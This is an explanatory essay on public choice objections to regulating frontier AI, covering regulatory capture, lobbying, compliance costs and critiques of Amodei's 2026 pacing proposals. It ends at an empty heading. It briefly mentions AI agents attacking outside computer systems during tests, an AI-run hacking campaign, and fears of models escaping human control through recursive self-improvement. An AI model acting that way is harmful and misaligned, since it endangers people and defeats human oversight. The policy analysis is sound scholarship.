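# Public choice objections to government action on AI risk

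## What does the objection say, if the state has a right to act?

Public choice is the economic study of politics. Economists in the field assume that voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to incentives much as people do in markets, and they ask what laws and agencies will result. Some of them, and some libertarian writers who share their outlook, now ask this about proposals to restrict artificial intelligence. Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Supporters of restrictions fear that these models will help criminals kill on a large scale, or that later models will outthink humans and escape their control.

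A reader can share those fears and still raise the public choice objection, because it concerns the governments that would impose the restrictions. Someone who raises it in its purest form accepts that the danger is real and that the state may use force against it, but doubts whether actual governments would use that force in a way that makes people safer.

### The right to act

The public choice objection does not refute the arguments that the state has a right to act. One such argument is that someone who exposes other people to a serious risk of death without their consent can violate their rights, even if by luck nobody dies, and that others may use force to stop the violation. The AI researcher Nate Soares, in the discussion under his post *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai*, describes taking such risks with no means of covering the loss as "an indirect form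 of probabilistic theft". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for an international ban, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a product that endangers only willing and informed customers is a matter between them and the company, while one that kills people on the far side of the planet is a matter for treaties. The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on the human right to life, which requires no libertarian premises.

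### Permission and wisdom

The state can have a right to act without having a good reason to. Similarly, a householder may have every right to tackle a burglar but be better off locking the bedroom door and ringing the police.

In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill distinguished a government's right to interfere from the case for interfering. He argued that only harm to others, or the probability of it, can justify society in interfering with a person, but that such harm does not always justify it. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, but nobody should stop him. This example fits AI poorly, because the losers of a fair contest have no right to be spared their loss. Mill's passage on free trade is closer. He fully accepts that society has the authority to regulate trade, because selling goods affects other people, but argues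 that restrictions on it are "wrong solely because they do not really produce the results" that their makers want.

Mill then turns to the prevention of crime, with poison as his case. The state may act before the murder, but he thinks its preventive powers are "far more liable to be abused" than its powers to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Poisons also have honest uses. He accepts a warning label, which infringes nobody's liberty, and a register of buyers, which barely hinders an honest purchase but greatly hinders a secret one. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He would accept a ban only if people used poison solely for murder.

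The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the corresponding point about economics in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1883). He argued that even alert, well-informed people pursuing their own interests can fail to produce the best result for the community. But this does not justify government intervention wherever laissez-faire falls short, he added, because the drawbacks of intervention may be worse. The drawbacks he listed resemble those later described by public choice theory. Intervention gives governments more favours to use corruptly. Manufacturers, landlords and other influential groups shape it to suit themselves, popular sentiment encourages waste, and central government takes on more than it can supervise. Officials also have less reason to work hard than owners do, though Sidgwick noted that the same is true of salaried managers in large companies. He expected many of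 these defects to shrink as politics improved.

That warning applies case by case, but Sidgwick goes further on tariffs. In a passage from the 1901 edition that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024) reproduces, he allows that protecting an industry might bring a gain in particular cases, but he does not expect actual governments to be "wise and strong enough" to keep protection within limits once producers start pressing for more. He concludes that the general harm will probably always outweigh the particular gains. This is an argument for a general rule against a whole class of measures, even if a particular measure has merit. Critics of AI regulation make both kinds of claim, but a general rule needs much more evidence than a case-by-case warning.

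But Sidgwick gives economists a smaller role where life and health are at stake. He treats the limits of intervention there as a question of degree and would impose trifling burdens, such as labelling poisons, without hesitation. For heavier burdens, he thinks the economist should report the cost and how much evasion is likely. He says the decision lies outside economics because life and health have no definite price.

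### Politics without romance

The modern theory begins from the complaint that economists had become good at finding market failures but careless about the remedy. A market failure is a case in which private incentives lead to a worse result than is achievable, for instance because a firm does not bear the harm it causes. A developer that collects the profits of a dangerous model while everyone else carries most of the danger fits the definition well. The complaint was made by James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, recalls that his colleagues compared real markets with an imaginary politics in which every correction worked perfectly, and he summed up the alternative as "politics without romance".

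The objection's central idea is government failure, which occurs when state action leaves people worse off than some feasible alternative, including doing nothing, would have. By this definition, a law that prevents half the harm it targeted is a government failure only if a feasible alternative would have done better.

Buchanan uses an example from his co-author Gordon Tullock to show how a failure can arise without wrongdoing. Each farmer in a district wants the community to repair his own road. Suppose a hundred farmers share all costs equally and each repair costs $1,000. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and vote to repair their own roads and no others. The total is $51,000, or $510 for every farmer in the district. A member of the bloc therefore gains if his repair is worth more than $510 to him, although it costs $1,000, while the other forty-nine farmers each pay $510 and get no repairs.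 The district has spent too much on roads even though everyone followed the rules of majority voting.

When a government can hand out such prizes, people will spend money and effort to win them, and the losers' effort is entirely wasted. Economists call this rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favour instead of production.

In his 2026 introduction to the field for Econlib, Michael Munger adds that a busy citizen has little reason to learn the details of a tariff or a licensing scheme, because one vote almost never decides an election. The industry concerned has strong reason to learn them. A rule that brings a large gain to a few firms and a small loss to each of millions of consumers can then survive for decades, because no single consumer loses enough to organise against it.

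None of this requires officials to be selfish. Buchanan accepts that people act from many motives, and that the economic model predicts behaviour less well in politics than in markets. Munger insists that motives are mixed in both, and he warns against the "mirror-image romance that markets are perfect". He also names goods that private bargains cannot always supply, including national defence, clean air and disease control. Protection against a dangerous AI system looks like another, since nobody can buy it for himself alone. So public choice does not imply that regulation is always wrong. Buchanan's remedy was to improve the rules under which politicians make laws.

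### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. The state may use force to stop AI development that endangers people who have not consented to the risk.
2. Voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists, each with incentives of their own, will produce whatever action the state takes.
3. Those incentives predictably distort the action.
4. The distorted action may leave people worse off than no action at all.
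5. So the right to act does not settle whether the state should act.

The first premise is a moral one, and both sides grant it here. The second describes how governments work and hardly anyone disputes it. The third and fourth are empirical, and they carry the weight. For the third, a critic has to show which way the incentives push and how hard, for example towards regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own interest. (Honest officials could still fail for a different reason, the knowledge problem: what they need to know lies scattered among people who cannot easily pass it on.)

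With the word "may" in its fourth premise, the argument is sound and rather modest. Even Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, writes that "Laws can still be bad laws". To reject a particular rule, the critic has to replace "may" with "probably would", and whether the objection succeeds then depends on how much danger there is without the rule.

Estimates of that danger vary widely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, many people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. A commenter under Soares's post cites 0.38% before 2100, from a group of forecasters with strong track records. With eight billion people alive, even a clumsy law that removed only a tenth of the danger would save 80 million lives in expectation on the first figure and about three million on the second. Ordinary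 waste is unlikely to outweigh either number. A critic who accepts such estimates therefore has to argue that distorted regulation would add to the danger or hold back benefits of similar size, such as new medicines. People who want frontier development to slow down may not even see slowness, a standard complaint against regulators, as a fault.

Many critics distrust this arithmetic. The commenter who did a similar calculation found the result "so Pascalian as to be almost cheating". James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), warns policymakers against "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a small chance of an enormous loss overrides every ordinary consideration. The warning has some force when the probability is a guess, but it concerns how to treat uncertain dangers and does not come from public choice.

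### Two objections that resemble it

Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, also shows how easily this objection gets mixed with the claim that AI risk is not real. He writes that the likelihood of a machine takeover "remains unclear" and complains that advocates of licensing and new agencies offer little evidence of the problem they want to solve. Better evidence about AI systems could remove these doubts about the danger. He also fears that governments will make rules hastily, before they understand what they face, and that concern would still apply if the danger were proven grave. He accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and substantial market failures exist.

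The public choice objection also differs from the claim that the state has no right to act. One libertarian makes both objections in commenting on Soares's proposal that AI companies pay in advance for the risks they impose. He first complains that the scheme would punish people who have not yet caused any harm. This objection concerns the state's right to act, and it would hold even if officials never abused their power. He then says that lawmakers would need wide discretion to set the payments and could easily abuse it against activities that ought to thrive. This is a public choice objection because it depends on how officials would use their power.

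Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is probably the clearest case of the public choice objection made without either of the others. Ball cites Mill and grants that free societies have a "legitimate interest" in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technologies, and he agrees that the practices of frontier companies pose unusual risks. But he argues against a central government regulator on grounds of practicality and political economy. He proposes instead that competing private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

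### What the state might do

Government interference, Sidgwick observed, comes in "various modes, and various degrees of intensity". For frontier AI the main ones are these, from the lightest to the heaviest:

- Disclosure: developers must report what they know about the dangers of their models and what precautions they take.
- Audits: outside assessors check those reports against the developer's own records, systems and models.
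- Licensing: an agency must approve a model and has the power to block it.
- A pause or ban: the state forbids development past a certain point, for a fixed time or until it sees proof of safety.

The objection applies with different strength to disclosure rules, audits and licensing. A disclosure rule gives officials few favors to trade and few judgments to get wrong, and Ball himself lists public information about models and risks among the safeguards worth encouraging. For audits, the strength of the objection depends a good deal on who picks the auditor and who pays. A licensing agency decides whether a product worth billions may exist, which makes it well worth lobbying, and it has to judge models that their own builders do not fully understand. Someone can therefore consistently support disclosure rules and oppose licensing.

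It is harder to say how far the objection applies to a ban. Officials who must refuse every request have fewer favours to grant than officials who may approve some, but they need far more power to enforce the ban. Yudkowsky would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, with conventional airstrikes as the last resort against a state that defied the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that its plan forgoes useful AI, gives up the American lead and "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though less risk, in its estimate, than the present course.

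## How can AI companies capture the rules meant to restrain them?

Regulatory capture can affect both the wording and the enforcement of rules, and it usually, though not always, benefits the regulated industry. Economists have explained it by looking at which groups organise and which hold the information.

### Who organises

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the few winners from a rule organise while its many small losers, like the consumers in Munger's tariff example, do not. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five firms by $30 million a year each and costs 100 million consumers $2 a year each, for a net loss of $50 million a year. Even a consumer who feels strongly about her $2 does better to let others campaign, because she benefits from a repeal whether or not she helped win it. The firms are also tempted to leave the lobbying to each other, but each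 has enough at stake that it would spend $1 million on lobbyists by itself to keep the rule.

An AI catastrophe would cost each person far more than $2. Olson's logic still applies, because one citizen's letter or donation barely changes the odds of winning protection, and she gets that protection whether or not she helped. Some people campaign anyway out of conviction, which the theory doesn't predict well.

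The Chicago economist George Stigler built on Olson in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so it can help an industry in ways that no customer can. Firms may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes or help fixing prices. Politicians want votes, campaign money and, according to ProMarket's (2021) account of the theory, jobs after they leave office. Small groups of producers can offer these more easily than scattered consumers can. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it.

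Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He also claimed too much, and a ProMarket essay written for the fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

### Who holds the information

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model a captured agency as selling its silence about a regulated firm's costs. Congress decides how the firm earns its money but does not know its true costs, which the agency sometimes discovers. If the agency reports that the firm could do the work cheaply, Congress will cut the firm's earnings. If the agency stays quiet, the firm keeps the difference, so it will pay up to that amount for silence.

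Silence about costs would be worthless if Congress already knew them. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* therefore concludes that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation. It measures inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. A summary of the working paper version adds that the group willing to pay the most does not automatically win.

In AI, the hidden fact might be a developer's test result showing that its model gives useful help to someone making a weapon. The developer knows the result and the agency may learn it, but legislators see only what the agency passes on. Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what the firm stands to gain or lose from the agency's report, for instance by paying a regulated utility close to its actual costs. An all-or-nothing licence for a frontier model raises those stakes instead, because a single report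 can determine whether the developer may sell its main product.

### Money, information, outlook and staff

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how this influence works in practice through 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly American. They held the interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad rules that no company sought and good rules that companies lobbied for.

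The definition is sensible but makes capture hard to prove, since an accuser must first establish what the public interest requires. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. They agreed more about how companies exert influence:

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, the standards and the choice of remedies | 15 |
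| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or steer researchers who advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer favours | 4 |

Money is the most familiar route to capture. It pays for donations, though few interviewees said much about those, and for lobbyists. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations hired 85% of them.

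AI companies can capture regulation by influencing what policymakers know, without paying anyone in government. Interviewees complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4, its leading model at the time, than about earlier models. They also complained that companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make America lose a race with China. University researchers often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, which can tilt their work towards questions the companies find useful.

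A shared outlook can also capture honest officials. They may come to see the industry's view as the informed one, or want to be near what one interviewee called "the cool tech CEO". Another interviewee, at a conference on fairness in computing, asked a small circle of people critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had.

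When staff move between government and AI companies, all of these routes to capture become stronger. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Another said that a top aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had gone to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Banning them would also deprive government of people who understand the technology.

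These opinions come from a small sample that Wei and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more worried. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he says capture occurs when organisations with economic or political power use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises his reasons: AI changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also describes the injustices that captured safety rules would probably create and criticises several proposals for preventing them. He makes a good case that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture. But the features he lists also make it harder for customers,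 courts and journalists to restrain AI companies when there is no regulator, so they are not enough to decide whether to have one.

### A test of the information channel

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of this theory. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite written comments before finalizing it, and companies could use those comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

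For their length, comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other group except individuals. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often, but nearly two-thirds of their citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

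Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. However, trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. Citation counts also miss unpublished facts about a company's own models, which are the kind of information that matters in Laffont and Tirole's theory. The study measures the information commenters supplied but not its effect on final rules. Earlier research by Susan Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

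### How a fixed cost favours large firms

A rule can help large companies even if it treats every company alike. Suppose a law requires every developer of general-purpose models to employ safety staff, pay for outside tests and file reports, which costs $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.04% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue but 50% for an entrant with $40 million, which will probably close, sell itself to a larger firm or never start.

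The large firm pays the $20 million too, so it gains only if the competition it avoids would have cost it more. Suppose the entrant's $40 million in sales would otherwise go to the large firm, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Getting rid of one such entrant is then worth $12 million a year, which is less than the duty costs, but getting rid of two is worth $24 million, so the large firm profits from the duty.

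If developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the entrant pays nothing and the advantage over it disappears. But a firm exactly at the line owes the full $20 million, or 4% of its revenue. A firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million therefore adds $1 million in revenue and $20 million in costs. At the same 30% profit margin, it would need about $566 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did just below the line. It might hold back its growth, split in two or sell itself to a much larger company that already has a safety department.

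A tax could start at zero at the threshold and rise gradually, but a duty to test a model is harder to phase in, because half a test may be worth very little. The exemption also depends on revenue, which is a poor measure of danger, since a company with few sales can still build a dangerous model. Legislators who put revenue thresholds into law have to accept some of these drawbacks.

Rules in other industries have also been harder on small firms than on large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

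The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a closer comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente's finding that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that it hit smaller firms disproportionately. Another study found that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect in May 2018, as websites moved to large suppliers that could bear the cost of compliance. These studies did not measure the privacy that people gained. They also do not show capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, because a law written to protect rights can burden small firms even if no large firm asked for it.

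Compliance costs may hardly matter to companies training frontier models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars. The $20 million compliance cost in the example would add 2% to the cost of such a run. The example fits better where a law also covers smaller companies that build cheaper models or adapt existing ones.

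### Lobbying for weaker rules

Much of the AI industry's lobbying has opposed heavier regulation, which companies would ask for if they mainly wanted to keep out rivals. Some companies have called for regulation, though their motives are disputed. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of those three said that developers were not seeking protection from rivals because they had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that has weakened as their sales have grown.

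The EU's AI Act is the main European example. Interviewees described attempts to widen its exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model counts as advanced. Either change would have freed more models from the stricter duties. One interviewee reported that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the AI industry.

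Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked more widely for this kind of interference in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. A summary of the same title by their research group, AIAL, describes a search for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, which found 249 cases. This is good evidence that companies tried to shape the rules, but it does not show how often they succeeded. The Act adopted in 2024 still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, so companies that wanted no such duties failed to prevent them.

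California's bill SB 1047 would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have done little to protect large developers from smaller competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

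The veto was capture only if the companies caused it and it harmed the public by blocking a bill that would have made Californians safer. Both points are disputed. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, for their own reasons.

The industry has since started spending on elections. In 2023, as Wei and colleagues noted, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 midterms and campaigned against strict state AI laws. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. These sums indicate how much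 the donors care about the rules, but they don't measure the effect on votes.

This evidence complicates the public choice objection. Companies do influence legislation, but when they weaken or block a safety law, the result is closer to the unregulated market that many critics of regulation prefer. A critic can still argue that legislators this open to pressure will write bad laws, whether they are pushed toward more regulation or less.

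### When a weak rule is worse than none

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a weak rule can lower safety. In the paper's model, a developer first invests in the performance and safety of a general-purpose system. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, can then improve both, and the developer and specialist share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the developer's system, for the finished product or for both.

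In the paper's simplest solved case, each unit of safety raises revenue by one unit, the two companies split that revenue equally, and adding an amount *x* of safety costs a company *x*². Performance works the same way and is left out here. Each company adds safety until a further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25, giving the finished product a safety level of 0.5. The developer receives 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

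Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer now invests nothing in safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself. The developer then collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Without the rule, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, so the developer would have earned less by investing nothing.

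In this example, a minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because free-riding would earn the developer only 0.15. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6. The harmful range runs from 0.375 to just under 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range, though sometimes a narrow one, exists whenever costs take this general quadratic form and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. They also find that safety never falls when the regulator targets only the general-purpose developer. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without rules, because neither can leave the work to the other.

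The result depends on strong assumptions: safety is a single number, the two companies' contributions to it add together, customers pay more for safer products, and both companies know the rules in advance and either obey them or leave the market. Adding the contributions together is reasonable for a filter that stops a medical chatbot from giving bad advice. It is much less reasonable for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because a hospital's precautions do nothing about a criminal who uses the model elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as proof that such an effect can exist and warn against treating them as policy advice.

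Even so, the model makes lobbying look worse when it seeks to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them, because that is the arrangement under which a weak rule can backfire. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named such a law among the captured outcomes they feared.

### Capture by other industries

Other groups besides AI companies also have reason to capture an AI regulator. Dean Ball, who proposes private certification instead of a central regulator, argues that lawyers, doctors, teachers' groups and media firms could capture one to block competition from AI. Models that draft contracts or interpret scans threaten the incomes of lawyers and doctors, who already have professional associations and long experience of lobbying. They could ask the agency to forbid such uses or to require a licensed professional to approve every answer,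 and they could sincerely argue that these rules are needed for safety.

Professions may also use AI regulation to protect their incomes, as they have used occupational licensing, one of the main examples in Stigler's 1971 article. Laffont and Tirole also allow for agencies that come to serve groups outside the regulated industry. Such groups would often oppose the AI companies, but a contest between two organised interests does not guarantee a good result for the public. The agency might become strict about chatbots that give legal advice but stay lenient about models that could help cause a catastrophe, because no profession loses income to the latter.

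This problem is more serious if the agency can approve or forbid any use of AI, because it then has something to offer every threatened profession. An agency limited to catastrophic misuse has much less to offer. Even without a new agency, the professions can ask legislatures and their existing licensing boards for protection.

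## Do AI companies profit from the rules safety campaigners ask for?

An industry can rarely win a rule by saying that the rule will make it richer, but it can benefit when others campaign for the rule for moral reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using bans on Sunday liquor sales as his example. Baptists campaign for a ban because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, gain from it because their legal competitors have to close that day. The two groups don't need to meet, and a legislator can vote for the ban on moral grounds while also taking the bootleggers' money.

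In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle restates the main prediction of his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory: regulation is especially durable when at least two groups support it, one for widely held moral reasons and the other for profit.

Stigler had explained why a small, organised industry can outbid a scattered public, but he left little room for people who sincerely want the rule. In Yandle's account, these people make the rule respectable, while the group that profits from it pays for the political work. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the moral appeal makes lobbying easier, because the public is less likely to protest at what would otherwise look like greed. The Baptists may still be right, since a Sunday ban can reduce drinking even as it enriches bootleggers.

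### From Altman's licence to Anthropic's "fear-mongering"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the United States should consider an agency to license powerful AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president soon endorsed licensing, and Google called for regulation. In Reason, Yandle allows that Altman's appeal may have been altruistic, but he points out that OpenAI would gain an advantage if it helped to write standards that every later company had to meet. He also distrusts "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, because competitors could learn what their rivals are building and start to behave like a cartel.

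OpenAI's later conduct fits only part of this argument. A year after Altman's testimony, it opposed California's SB 1047, which suggests that it did not welcome every regulation that would burden its rivals. Its opposition would make more sense if it wanted a federal licence that it would help to design and disliked a state bill that other people had written.

The R Street Institute explains why leading AI companies might want protection from competitors. The technical lead has moved between five or six companies, another ten are close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street thinks many safety campaigners are sincere, but that by drawing legislators' attention to possible harms, they give industry lobbyists an opening to shape the rules. This is good evidence that companies have an incentive to seek protection, but falling prices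 also give them a reason to oppose any rule that raises their costs, and R Street names no AI rule that a company has used to shut out a rival.

In 2025 critics began to make this charge against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said that Anthropic exaggerated them to serve an agenda. In October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened startups. After Anthropic's report of an AI-run hacking campaign alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him in November that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun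 thought they wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

The accusers also had interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Meta at the time gave its main models away. Yandle's theory applies equally to opposition to regulation, since people who sincerely defend free innovation can have allies who would profit from weak rules.

### What Amodei proposed

The fullest test of the theory so far began on 12 September 2026, after a summer when AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. It proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as the non-profit model tester METR, with the same kind of standing access that employees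 have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. The third step was to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation and set out five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
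- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models and audit developers. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
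- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block models that fell short.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better versions of themselves with no human involved. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the opposite side, reporting the view of AI video startup co-founder Brivael Le Pogam that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Le Pogam expected the large companies to write the rules and shut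 out later competitors. In August, Sacks had already called a similar plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

### Would it be a cartel?

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, responded to the September essay by saying that the companies should police themselves without a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* develops that charge. Members of a cartel agree to compete less, but each can gain by cheating, so cartels tend to collapse unless somebody enforces the agreement. Frontier companies spend enormous sums trying to overtake each other and would all save money if they slowed down together. A legal speed limit would stop them cheating, and embedded evaluators would catch them if they tried. The column compares this to railways that lobbied for published rates to stop members secretly undercutting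 one another. It also notes that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

The resemblance to a cartel is real, but it doesn't reveal the companies' motive, because a sincere agreement to slow down would need the same enforcement. Without it, a company that kept its word would lose ground to one that didn't. Ordinary cartels also restrict sales or fix prices, whereas Amodei's waiting period would do neither to models already on the market. The column suggests that the companies want relief because they are losing money. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was winning the race.

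### Who would do the checking?

Critics also say the evaluators would have close ties to Anthropic. According to The American Conservative, the evaluator METR gets part of its money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic.

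These connections would worry any bank auditor. But the column also reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, which is consistent with everything above. The column doesn't give the size or date of any grant, so readers can't tell from it how much METR depends on this one funder.

METR's published work has both helped and hurt Anthropic. Its investigation of OpenAI's agents supplied the main example in Amodei's September essay. Freedom Bunker reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding supports Amodei's case for a speed limit, but the redactions make Anthropic look secretive. They also suggest that a company can weaken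 an evaluator's work without influencing its staff. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Payment creates a more direct conflict of interest than old friendships do. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which Accenture would risk losing if its findings embarrassed Anthropic.

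Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that outside auditors are only formally independent of Anthropic. Its evidence is gossip about shared houses and love affairs, and it cites no contracts or grants. The column also quotes Amodei saying that evaluators "could come directly from the government", which undercuts its claim that his plan must rely on Anthropic's associates.

### The stock market listing

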